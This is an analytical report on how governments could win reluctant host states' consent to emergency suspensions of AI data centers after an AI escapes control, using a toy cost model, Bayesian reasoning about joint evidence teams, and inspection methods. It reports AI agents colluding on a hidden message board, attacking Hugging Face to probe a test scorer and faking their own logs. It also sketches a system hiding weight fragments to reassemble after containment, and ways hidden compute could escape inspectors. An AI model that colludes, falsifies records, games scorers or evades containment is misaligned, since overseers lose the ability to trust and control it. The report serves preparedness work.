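# Reassurance and Compensation to Win Reluctant States' Consent to Emergency AI Suspensions

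## What an emergency suspension asks of a state, and why it may refuse

An emergency suspension is a temporary halt of AI computing at named sites to contain a dangerous system. It ends when stated conditions are met. A government can order one on its own territory, but the case is harder when the sites are abroad. One government, or a group of them (the requesting state), may conclude that an AI system has escaped its operators and is running in data centers on another state's territory. It can ask that state (the host state) to stop the computing there, but the host state can refuse.

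Proposals for winning a host state's consent rely on reassurance and compensation. Reassurance is anything that convinces the host that the danger is real or that nobody will use its compliance against it. Compensation is money, goods or services that offset what the host loses by suspending. No state is known to have asked another for such a suspension, so the evidence on both consists of proposals, tabletop exercises and analogies with nuclear, health and environmental agreements.

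*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) called for a "symmetric international off-switch" with which the United States, the United Kingdom, China and others could rapidly deactivate AI systems worldwide. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists multinational protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models, using the emergency committee under the World Health Organization's health regulations as its model. Either scheme would work only if each government carried out its own part of the suspension in an emergency.

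### Why one state's safety depends on another's data centers

The danger in question is loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US research organization RAND, defines it as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts a narrower definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report: the system operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The term already appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and in the code of practice under the EU AI Act (Apollo Research, *The Loss of Control Playbook*, 2025), but its meaning is still unsettled. An incident can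 therefore meet RAND's definition while the host state still thinks it can easily regain control, so the requesting and host governments disagree before looking at any evidence.

Commercial models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centers, as Vox notes, and an escaped system could spread further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) opens with a hypothetical case in which a frontier system breaks out of its security measures, copies itself to many rentable servers and carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. The international community then shuts down and deletes every copy. The scenario assumes that every state with a copy on its territory cooperates.

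Whether all of the states must agree depends on whether the copies depend on one another. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), stopping one instance stops the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on it or if someone can interrupt them too. Suppose copies run in countries A and B. If those in B take their instructions from a machine in A, then A can stop the activity on its own. If each copy can work independently, only B can decide to shut down the copies there, and until it does, they can attack A's networks or copy themselves back once A reconnects.

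Requesting a suspension makes sense only in some cases. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward if the system runs in data centers that investigators can locate, for example by tracing its IP address. If the system has spread to personal computers, it is unclear whether shutdown is feasible. Gruetzemacher's "self-exfiltration window" falls between these cases, when a capable system has recently become independent but still relies on identifiable computers and networks. He expects this window to be narrow, so a host's consent becomes less useful with each day it takes to obtain.

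The requesting state could try to act without consent. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three methods that the United States might use alone and at short notice: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear warheads detonated in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools built to hunt the rogue system. He estimates that one detonation produces a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 detonations. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the first one for a preemptive strike. He concludes that unilateral action at short notice is risky and probably insufficient, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. He does not examine local measures such as cutting power to data centers, which are what a suspension consists of. On foreign soil,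 these measures require either the host state's agreement or a violation of its sovereignty.

American officials seem to see the need for cooperation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a two-hour exercise in which current and former officials and analysts played the US president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading worldwide. Players in all four runs called international cooperation, including with China, vital. But nobody played a government asked by another country to switch off its own data centers, so the exercises are only indirect evidence of how such a government would reason.

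### What the host would have to do

A suspension begins when operators isolate the named sites, cutting their outside connections so that copies of the system can neither leave nor receive instructions. Players in the RAND exercises considered isolating possibly compromised data centers a "no-regret" measure, worth taking whoever was behind the attack, but they were thinking of data centers under their own government's authority. The request may also grow in scale. Gruetzemacher places measures confined to a single data center in his mildest class and the shutdown of computing clusters or whole cloud regions in the next, and he doubts that an incident too large for one site would stop at two or three.

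Next, operators stop the programs running on the machines. It is often unclear who must do this. *The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to "come to a halt in a safe state" but does not define that state or explain how to reach it. Under the same act, a company that relabels or substantially modifies a system takes over the provider's duties, though the company that trained the model may still be running it. The duty to act can thus pass to the party less able to stop the system. In the United States, an executive order divides AI security tasks among five senior officials without naming a lead. A host with rules like these could agree to a suspension and then spend days working out whom to give the order to.

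Preserving evidence can require delaying a shutdown, because a computer loses the contents of its working memory when the power goes off. *Containment actions*, a set of course notes by a practitioner, gives two anecdotes. One client shut its machines down before the investigators arrived and lost all the evidence in memory. In a similar incident, an immediate shutdown stopped a planted self-destruct program before it could run. Anecdotes cannot settle which risk is greater in an AI emergency, but the choice affects consent, because the contents of memory may be the best proof the host will ever see that the danger was real. They may also include the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

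Restarting is the step most likely to cause a quarrel. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops the system from acting freely, from threat neutralization, which removes it. If operators lift containment before the threat is gone, the system can act freely again. He sketches how a system might prepare for this by hiding pieces of its weights on consumer devices and leaving behind a small program that monitors the news for signs that governments are relaxing, then reassembles the model. This is a thought experiment, and he concedes that the computing burden might be excessive. His practical advice is to bring machines back in a "safe mode" for diagnostics until someone has verified that the threat is gone. A requesting state therefore cannot honestly promise the host a fixed end date, and a suspension requested for fourteen days may last longer.

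### Six motives for refusal

The simplest reason a state may refuse is that it doesn't believe in the danger. Somani and colleagues found that governments have no common framework for analyzing loss of control and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Such an incident is also unlikely to begin dramatically. The Institute for Security and Technology's interview *Q&A* (2026) warns against expecting it to happen overnight, and RAND's *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* notes how hard it is to tell the early stages of a major cyber incident from a routine one. States are therefore asked to suspend when the evidence is weakest. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents at the platform Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal, which VOA recounts, make the general danger easier to believe, but they don't show that any particular request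 is justified.

A host may also accept that something has gone wrong but suspect that the request to suspend is a pretext. In November 2026 Washington began to require licenses for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the aim was to keep Chinese firms from using such chips through data centers in third countries. If the United States then asked one of those five governments to switch off data centers, that government could easily see the request as another way to pursue the same policy. The two largest AI powers also suspect each other's motives, even though they have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche,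 who finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack.

A suspension would also do economic damage. Idle data centers earn nothing, their customers lose services, and the losses spread to anyone who relies on those customers. Players in the RAND exercises expected their emergency measures to have significant side effects on the economy and society, and they asked for estimates that nobody could give them. Not knowing the extent of the damage may deter a government as much as the damage itself. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorize a shutdown if they know that the harm will be manageable.

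A host may fear that rivals will use the pause to overtake it, steal from it, attack it, or keep it suspended. In the exercises, players worried about opportunistic aggression by China and other states while the United States was busy with the crisis, and they wanted ways to deter it. The players represented a government under attack, but a host that switches off its own computing at a foreign government's request has at least as much reason to worry. The fear is stronger when the race is close. VOA cites Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who describes China as behind the United States but near enough to believe it can catch up.

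Sovereignty and domestic politics can block a suspension even when the government accepts the facts. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, President Trump told other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). An AI system that needs suspending could as plausibly be running in the United States as in any other country. A president who has said this in public would suffer politically at home if he halted American data centers because foreigners asked him to, and his opponents could attack him for it without knowing whether the danger was real.

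The last motive for refusing is the wish to capture the system. An AI that frightens several governments is presumably capable, and a state that hosts copies of it already nearly possesses it. The state may only want to study the system for defense. Players in the RAND exercises thought it would be valuable to capture and analyze versions of the rogue model, because they needed to understand it to fight it. But other governments can't tell from outside whether a state is keeping the weights to study them or to use them.

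These motives pose different problems, so a measure that solves one can be useless against another. When the host doubts the danger or suspects a pretext, the problem is mainly that the requesting state knows something about the danger, or about its own intentions, that the host does not. Assurances do little here, because a government acting in bad faith would offer the same ones. The host needs evidence that would look different if the danger were not real or the request were a pretext.

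Fear of exploitation is a commitment problem, meaning that it is hard to believe a promise that its maker will later have reason to break. Better information does not remove the problem, because the requesting state may sincerely intend not to exploit the suspension on the first day and change its mind by the tenth, when its rival's data centers are shut down. The wish to capture the system creates the same problem in reverse, since the host cannot easily prove that it will delete its last copy.

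Even a host that believes everything it hears and trusts everyone involved would still face economic loss and political embarrassment, and would give up the benefit of a captured model. Money can make up for some of this. But it may not help a government whose voters object to taking orders from abroad, and it could make matters worse if they see the payment as a bribe.

### An illustrative condition for consent

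A simple inequality puts the motives side by side. It is an illustration devised for this purpose, with invented numbers, and no published model stands behind it. The host consents if

p × r × D + T ≥ C + x × E + S + K

The left side is what the host gains by complying, which is the harm it expects to avoid plus any payment. The right side is what it gives up. The example host is an invented state with 400 megawatts of AI data centers, and the requesting state wants it to stop them for 14 days. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

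| Term | Meaning | Starting value | Measures meant to move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | The host's belief that the danger is real | 0.01 | Joint technical teams; neutral inspection |
| r | Share of the harm that its compliance averts | 0.2 | Reciprocal suspension, if the system also runs in the requesting state |
| D | The host's loss if the harm comes | 200 | None |
| T | Compensation | 0 | Compensation |
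| C | Cost of the suspension | 0.6 | Protocols agreed in advance, if they make the halt shorter or narrower |
| x | Chance that someone exploits the pause | 0.1 | Reciprocal suspension; guarantees against exploitation |
| E | Loss from exploitation | 10 | Reciprocal suspension; guarantees against exploitation |
| S | Political cost | 0.3 | Reciprocal suspension; protocols agreed in advance |
| K | Value of capturing the system | 0.2 | Neutral inspection that confirms deletion |

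In a joint technical team, experts from both states examine the evidence together. Under neutral inspection, people who answer to neither state check the sites. In a reciprocal suspension, the requesting state also stops comparable computing of its own. Suspicion that the request is a pretext lowers p, because a request from a distrusted government is weak evidence of danger, and it also raises x, so it has no separate term.

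With these values the left side is 0.01 × 0.2 × 200 + 0 = 0.4 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.1. The host therefore refuses, and the gap is $1.7 billion. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) counts an event as an AI catastrophe if it causes at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and D, at $200 billion, is far above that threshold. The left side is still small because the host sees only a 1 percent chance that the danger is real and expects its own compliance to avert only a fifth of the harm.

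Changing one term at a time shows how much each can contribute. A payment of $1.7 billion would be enough by itself, as would evidence that raised p from 1 percent to 5.25 percent. Each additional percentage point of belief is worth as much to the requesting state as $400 million in compensation. Removing every risk of exploitation would eliminate the largest item on the right, but would still leave 1.1 on that side against 0.4 on the left. Raising r would not be enough alone either, because even if the host's compliance averted all of the harm, the left side would reach only 2.0, just short of the 2.1 needed. The ranking would change with different starting values.

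The inequality also leaves out several considerations. It treats r as fixed, but r depends on what other hosts do. If a system runs in five countries and any surviving copy can rebuild the rest, one country's shutdown may avert almost nothing until the other four follow, so each government has a reason to wait for the others. The inequality also models a single yes-or-no decision, which omits the value of waiting. The evidence may be better in three days, although the system may also be in a stronger position by then. Threats are missing too. Sanctions, or the prospect of a strike on the data centers, would make refusal worse for the host, but might also raise S by making consent look like surrender. Finally, D counts only the host's own losses, so the inequality understates how willing a government would be to agree if it cares about deaths elsewhere.

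The condition also assumes that a state is a single decision-maker with a single budget. In practice, a cloud company may bear C while the treasury receives T and the minister who signs the order bears S. The terms also affect one another. A visit by foreign experts may convince the host that the danger is real, but it also shows those experts what the host's data centers contain.

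## Joint technical teams to examine the evidence

In a joint technical team, experts from the host government and the requesting state examine the evidence together, so the host government hears about the danger from its own experts. This mainly helps when the host government doubts the danger or suspects that the request is a pretext.

### What a warning is worth

Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, compares the planned US-Chinese channel for AI incident alerts with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Those centers grew out of a 1987 agreement between Washington and Moscow and pass short formatted notices around the clock. But the AI channel has no means of verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). A government that receives an alert would have to decide for itself whether to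 believe it.

A host government has little reason to believe a rival's warning that an AI system has escaped. The rival gives up almost nothing by sending one (economists call such messages cheap talk), and if it wanted the host's data centers idle, it would send the same warning whether or not a system had escaped. A similar problem arose in early 2026, when the United States alleged that China had secretly set off a very small nuclear explosion in June 2020. China rejected the claim, as Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 2/10/26* (2026) records, and Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* calls the available data from international and civilian monitoring stations inconclusive. A government that already distrusted Washington had no strong reason to believe the allegation.

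How far a team's finding should move the host follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Let p be the host's belief beforehand, t the chance that the team reports a danger when there is one, and f the chance that it reports one when there is none (the false alarm rate). After a positive finding the host's belief is

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

The host in the earlier example starts with a 1 percent estimate that the danger is real. If a team that detects real dangers 90 percent of the time and has a 17 percent false alarm rate reports a danger, that estimate rises to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1683), or about 5 percent. With a 2 percent false alarm rate, it rises to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198), or about 31 percent. The table adds a rival's bare warning and a rough first check. All the rates are invented.

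| What the host learns | Chance of this if the danger is real | Chance of this if it is not | Host's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival sends a warning | 95% | 90% | 1.1% |
| A rough first check is positive | 90% | 40% | 2.2% |
| A team with 17% false alarms reports danger | 90% | 17% | 5.1% |
| A team with 2% false alarms reports danger | 90% | 2% | 31% |

The host in the example needs to believe there is a 5.25 percent chance of real danger to consent. A team with a 17 percent false alarm rate leaves it about $70 million short, and a 16 percent rate is just low enough to win its consent. Better detection would help much less. A team that never missed a real danger but still had a 17 percent false alarm rate would raise the host's belief to only 5.6 percent.

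A joint team can raise a false alarm because its experts make a mistake or because the requesting state planted the evidence. Suppose the experts wrongly find a danger in 2 percent of harmless cases, and the host sees a 15 percent chance that the requesting state, with no real danger to report, would plant evidence good enough to fool them. The false alarm rate is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.02, or about 17 percent. More skillful experts can reduce only the 2 percent error, so to get the rate below 15 percent, the team has to establish where the evidence came from.

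A government also makes its request more credible by agreeing to a joint examination, even before the host's experts have found anything. If it had invented the danger, it would be risking a negative finding, which from the better team would cut the host's belief in the danger to about 0.1 percent and probably end the matter.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The closest precedent for such an examination is the outside investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, though it involved a company and invited researchers rather than two states. In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents must break into a target program through a specified flaw. Hundreds of the agents attacked the platform Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. On July 29 OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan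 Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had improvised to communicate. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for data but could not take it directly from OpenAI's systems. They also could not run the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI chose the dates under study and could strike any non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that they disclosed in the report any removal that was important to their conclusions.

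The visit was supposed to last two days but grew to six, spread over three visits, because the transcripts OpenAI first supplied were too narrow a sample. OpenAI had picked these transcripts, about 285 in all, by searching for signs of the intrusion. The report came out on August 26, four weeks after the agreement and more than six weeks after the attack ended.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent had secretly substituted one command for another. The fakes the investigators found were small trials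 and easy to spot, but the investigators concede that they could have missed subtler ones.

They also had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model, using about $400,000 in free computing credits. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

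A joint team would have to determine whether a reported system is present at the named sites, whether it is out of control, and whether suspending those sites would help. The investigators at OpenAI answered the equivalent of the first question fairly well, since they identified which models took part. On the second, they documented agents that recognized the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway, but Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence in the same case that the agents acted of their own volition. The investigators did not examine whether switching anything off would have helped, because the agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and of OpenAI's planned repairs.

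Some readers thought the terms were too narrow. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, called them extremely restrictive and wanted the investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash. The investigators admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced how they handled editing and redactions.

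### The same work between rival states

That investigation depended on goodwill that two rival governments would not have. OpenAI invited the outsiders in, attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and twice asked them back to see more. A host government that suspected a pretext would not want to volunteer extra data to the state accusing it, and that state's experts would not accept the host's word that it had removed nothing.

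The requesting state would first hand over what it has, such as network addresses in the host state, records from the machines the system attacked, and perhaps the weights, if one of its companies trained the model. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* advises states that want to check each other's military AI to agree first on what they will share, from weights and code to training data and logs, with privacy protections so that nobody has to hand over everything. An emergency team needs the same agreement, and states that start drafting it after a system has escaped will lose days.

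Much of the evidence will belong to companies in the host state, and the host government may be unable to get it. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis in a Slovenian newspaper, reports that no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. In China, many of the most capable specialists work in private research institutes that have no authority to inspect companies' internal logs. Al-Sayed notes that some of the recent break-ins became known only because companies reported them. Paul Triolo, a China specialist interviewed by VOA, thinks both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents. Without such powers, a host could appoint excellent experts but have no evidence for them to examine. Its budget may also be small. Delo puts the yearly budget of the main US agency for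 testing AI at $15 million, and the three investigators at OpenAI used $400,000 of computing in six days.

The next step is to establish the chain of custody, a record of who has held each item since its collection. For digital evidence the usual tool is a hash, a short string computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. Both delegations compute the hash on receipt, sign it, and work only on copies. But a hash cannot show that the file was genuine to begin with. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights on a cluster running the software that stored the message board's records, and OpenAI copied those records on July 20. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the records but cannot rule it out. A hash made on July 20 would not have revealed any earlier changes. The delegations should therefore copy and sign the host's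 records as soon as the host admits the team, before anyone starts analyzing them.

The analysts then examine logs, which record what a machine did, and network traces, which record what it sent and received. A system that can break into data centers may be able to falsify logs there, so the team has to compare records that different parties keep. Wijk and colleagues did this on a small scale when they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

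Two states could make such a comparison more convincing, because each holds one end of the connection. Suppose the requesting state's log records 4 gigabytes arriving from an address in the host state at 3:12 a.m. The host's telephone company should then have a record of 4 gigabytes leaving at 3:12. To forge the match, the requesting state would also need to alter the phone company's records, and the host's experts are best placed to judge how hard that would be.

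Traffic leads the team to particular machines, but the team still has to show that the reported system is running on them. If both delegations have a file of weights, they can compare hashes without showing each other the contents. An exact match is close to proof, but a mismatch proves little, because further training, compression, or any change the system made to itself would also change the hash. After a mismatch, the team would have to ask the suspect copy and a reference copy the same few thousand questions, inside a sealed network, and measure how closely the answers agree. Supplying the reference copy is a lot to ask of anyone, because it means giving a dangerous model to a foreign team.

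Cryptography may offer a way around this. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes methods by which one party can run an agreed program on private data and prove to another that it used the right program and data, revealing only the result. The program could measure the distance between two sets of model weights. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes physicists who propose a similar method for warheads. They would shine neutrons through a warhead and a reference item to learn whether the two differ without learning the design. The analogy is imperfect because a warhead doesn't change between measurements, while an operator can swap one model for another in minutes. Proof about the current file therefore doesn't show what the machine was running earlier.

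The hardest question for rivals to settle together may be whether the system is out of control. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks a country under attack might struggle to tell an accident from an order. If the system is present and has not escaped control, somebody is directing it, and the obvious suspect is the host. The host's experts therefore have a reason to deny the system's presence if they can, and to say it has escaped control even if it has not. The team needs direct evidence of whether the system is under control, such as instructions that the operators sent and the system ignored.

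Even if the team finds that control has been lost, a suspension might not work. In the inequality given earlier, presence and loss of control determine p, while the usefulness of a suspension determines r, the share of the harm averted. A host that put p at 31 percent would still refuse if its compliance averted only 2 percent of the harm, because the expected benefit, 0.31 × 0.02 × 200, is about 1.2 and the costs are 2.1. So the team also has to look for copies elsewhere and find out whether they depend on the ones in the host state.

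The joint team finishes by writing a shared finding that answers each question separately, including whether the AI system is present and whether it is out of control. The finding gives the evidence for each answer and the members' confidence in it. Members who disagree put their reasons in the same document. The host government has more reason to trust its own experts' agreement if they could have objected in writing and chose to sign. If those experts accept that the system is present but dispute that it is out of control, the two governments know which test to run next.

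### Two precedents

American and Soviet scientists did technical work together at a time when their governments distrusted each other. In 1974 the two governments had agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. In the 1980s Washington accused Moscow of exceeding the limit, based on seismic waves recorded abroad. Moscow denied it, and some seismologists thought the American estimates were too high because the hard rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves more strongly than the rock in Nevada.

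In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the American and Soviet governments each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, in Nevada on August 17 and in Kazakhstan on September 14. The Americans favored a method that uses a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The Soviet side preferred seismic measurement, and the scientists used both methods. In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules for the treaty, which entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

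The experiment tested instruments on explosions that everyone knew were coming, with months to prepare. It is therefore weak evidence of how a joint team would perform in an emergency, but it does suggest a way to make such a team credible beforehand. Two states could each place a harmless test model in some of their data centers and let the other's experts look for it. The experts' errors would provide measured detection and false alarm rates for the example above. If they searched 150 sites without the model and raised no false alarms, they could claim with 95 percent confidence, by a common statistical rule of thumb, that their false alarm rate was below about 2 percent.

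Others have drawn on the same history. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites the experiment as an inspiration for research on verifying AI agreements. *Trust, but P(verify)*, a 2026 essay by Panda and James McKeon, proposes an expert verification exchange and urges specialists to prepare the technical work even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. It also cautions that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political ones, which no exchange of experts can remove by itself.

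The COVID-19 origins study that the World Health Organization (WHO) convened in China shows how badly a joint team can fare when the host controls the data. Seventeen Chinese and 17 international experts worked together from January 14 to February 10, 2021, more than a year after the first known cases. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said the team had asked for raw data on 174 early patients but received a summary. When the report appeared in March, the WHO's director-general said the international members had told him they had difficulty getting raw data. Fourteen governments, including the United States, Britain and Japan, complained that the study had come late and lacked complete, original data and samples. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, disputed this. He said Chinese law barred visitors from taking some data away, but all members had examined it together in Wuhan.

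The report judged a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international side, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterpart had agreed to mention the laboratory theory only if the report recommended no specific studies to pursue it. Readers of the report could not have known about this bargain, which is the kind that recorded dissent would reveal. The comparison with AI is loose, because the scientists were reconstructing a past event and nobody was asking China to switch anything off. A host state facing an emergency suspension would have more to lose from a positive finding, and its data would be easier to delete.

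### Secrecy, hazardous evidence and lost time

A requesting state may know about an escaped system because it has secret access to the host's networks, and sharing its evidence would show the host where that access is. If the host's records still exist, the state can instead tell the joint team only where to look, for example by listing forty machines and the kind of traffic to search for, and let the team find its own evidence. But a state with secret access could also have planted that evidence, and the host will consider this possibility. Archived records that an intruder could not have reached therefore deserve the most weight.

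The host has secrets too, and may see the foreign experts as spies. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests came down to the number of yearly on-site inspections. Washington wanted seven, so that it could tell earthquakes from explosions, while Moscow suspected espionage and would accept three at most. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests. A joint team can protect the host's secrets better than those inspectors could, because the host's own experts can handle the most sensitive machines and pass on only the results, but the requesting state must then trust those experts more.

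The evidence can itself be dangerous. Anyone who obtains a model's weights has the system, and a reader may learn from transcripts of an attack how to repeat it. Wijk and colleagues worried that reading the agents' transcripts might have made their own AI analysts more inclined to collude with other agents. A team can reduce these risks by leaving the weights where they are, working on machines without outside connections, and exchanging signatures (patterns that identify an attack) instead of the attack code. Each precaution limits what the team can learn. OpenAI prudently encrypted the internal model, but this kept the investigators from testing how the model behaves.

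Time is a more serious problem. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR estimates that a full investigation of an incident and its root causes could take weeks or months. Even the narrower investigation at OpenAI took four weeks, twice as long as the 14-day suspension in the example. An escaped system could have copied itself far beyond the named sites by then.

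A provisional suspension would give the team time. The host cuts the named sites' outside connections for, say, three days so that nothing can escape, but leaves the machines powered so that the contents of memory survive for the experts. If the cost of the halt and the risk of exploitation both shrink in proportion to its length, the right side of the host's inequality falls from 2.1 to about 0.84, and the belief it needs drops from 5.25 percent to about 2.1 percent. The rough first check in the table would meet that threshold even with 40 percent false alarms. METR also suggests narrower initial investigations, which could establish basic facts sooner. The calculation is optimistic in assuming that the host will extend the halt if the full finding is positive. If the host does not, three days of isolation avert much less harm.

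The two governments would still have to agree on what happens if the team has not finished on the third day. The host's experts could end the halt by working slowly if it lapses automatically, and the requesting state's experts could prolong it the same way if it continues until the team reports. A possible compromise is to allow one extension of fixed length if the team has jointly confirmed that the system is present, which is the quickest point to check. Otherwise the halt would lapse. Governments could write this rule in advance, when they appoint the team. During the three days, the requesting state would also want to know that the host has cut the connections, and it may not accept the host's experts as witnesses.

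## Inspection by neutral parties

A host that agrees to suspend still has to show that its machines have stopped. It may not want a rival's engineers in its data centers, so inspectors who answer to neither government would check instead. If they find that the host has complied, it is harder for the requesting state to allege cheating and escalate. What the inspectors learn about the site is also less likely to reach a rival, which lowers x, the chance that someone exploits the pause.

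David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed a pact with China to slow AI development because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports. Data centers would keep running under such a pact, so inspectors would have to find out what they were computing, whereas in an emergency suspension inspectors mostly have to find out whether the machines are off.

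Inspectors can confirm that a chip is off much more easily than they can establish what a running chip is doing. A chip without electricity computes nothing, so inspectors needn't understand the models on the site and the operator can't use software to deceive them. A running chip might be serving a hospital or an escaped system, and from outside the two can look the same. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, therefore treat complete shutdown as the reliable fallback when monitoring leaves doubt, since an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. They cite a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) that has a similar rule. If inspectors can't establish how hardware is being used, the operator switches it off and the inspectors keep checking that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether this is technically feasible, not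 whether a sovereign state would accept it.

### What inspectors would check

Inspectors would probably start by clamping a meter around every cable that feeds the site and watching the power draw fall. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, points out that they also need to know how much power the site can generate itself, because backup generators may feed the machines without passing the meter. These checks work today with ordinary equipment, but they can miss small loads. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a model can answer queries efficiently on a few dozen to a few hundred chips. At about one kilowatt per chip, a copy on 64 chips draws 64 kilowatts. The hypothetical host in the earlier example has 400 megawatts of data centers, or roughly 400,000 chips, and the lights, pumps and ventilation in buildings of that size could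 easily hide one copy's power draw.

Power readings are harder to interpret when machines are idle but still powered, as they would be during the three-day provisional halt described earlier. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models an accelerator board with a fixed overhead of 250 watts and up to about 850 watts more when it is working. At that ratio, the host's sites would draw about 90 megawatts with every chip idle, and secretly running 1 percent of the chips would add only 3 megawatts. Inspectors would need meters on individual racks to notice the increase.

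Inspectors can also estimate a site's power use from its cooling system. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so chips that run on an undeclared cable or generator still warm the cooling water. Carrying away one megawatt with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius takes about 24 liters a second, which an inspector can check with a flow meter and two thermometers. But large cooling systems respond slowly, and a single copy would be as hard to detect this way as with the power meter. Satellites might allow a cruder check without anyone entering the site. Data centers are identifiable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider this method reliable above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 high-end chips, though it may fail below that.

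Inspectors can confirm a network disconnection from inside and outside the site. Inside, they follow each fiber to where it enters the building, unplug it and seal the socket. Outside, the telecommunications companies that carry the site's traffic confirm that the traffic has stopped. This requires no new technology, but the inspectors have to find every link, including satellite terminals, private cables to a neighboring building and the mobile modem in a generator's control box. A technician can also carry data out on a drive. And a disconnected site may still be computing, so this check can't replace the power reading.

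Seals show whether anyone has undone these steps. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) tamper-evident seals the most significant precedent for detailed inspection of hardware. A seal on a circuit breaker locked in the off position shows whether someone has closed the breaker, but it can't stop them, and inspectors find out only when they next check the seal.

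Cameras can monitor a site between inspectors' visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the tamper-proof cameras that the IAEA uses as preferable but notes that they are not sold commercially. It suggests an off-the-shelf model with a built-in security chip, though it reports finding no information on whether that camera records time and place in its images. Without a trustworthy time stamp, a host could replay old footage of an idle data hall.

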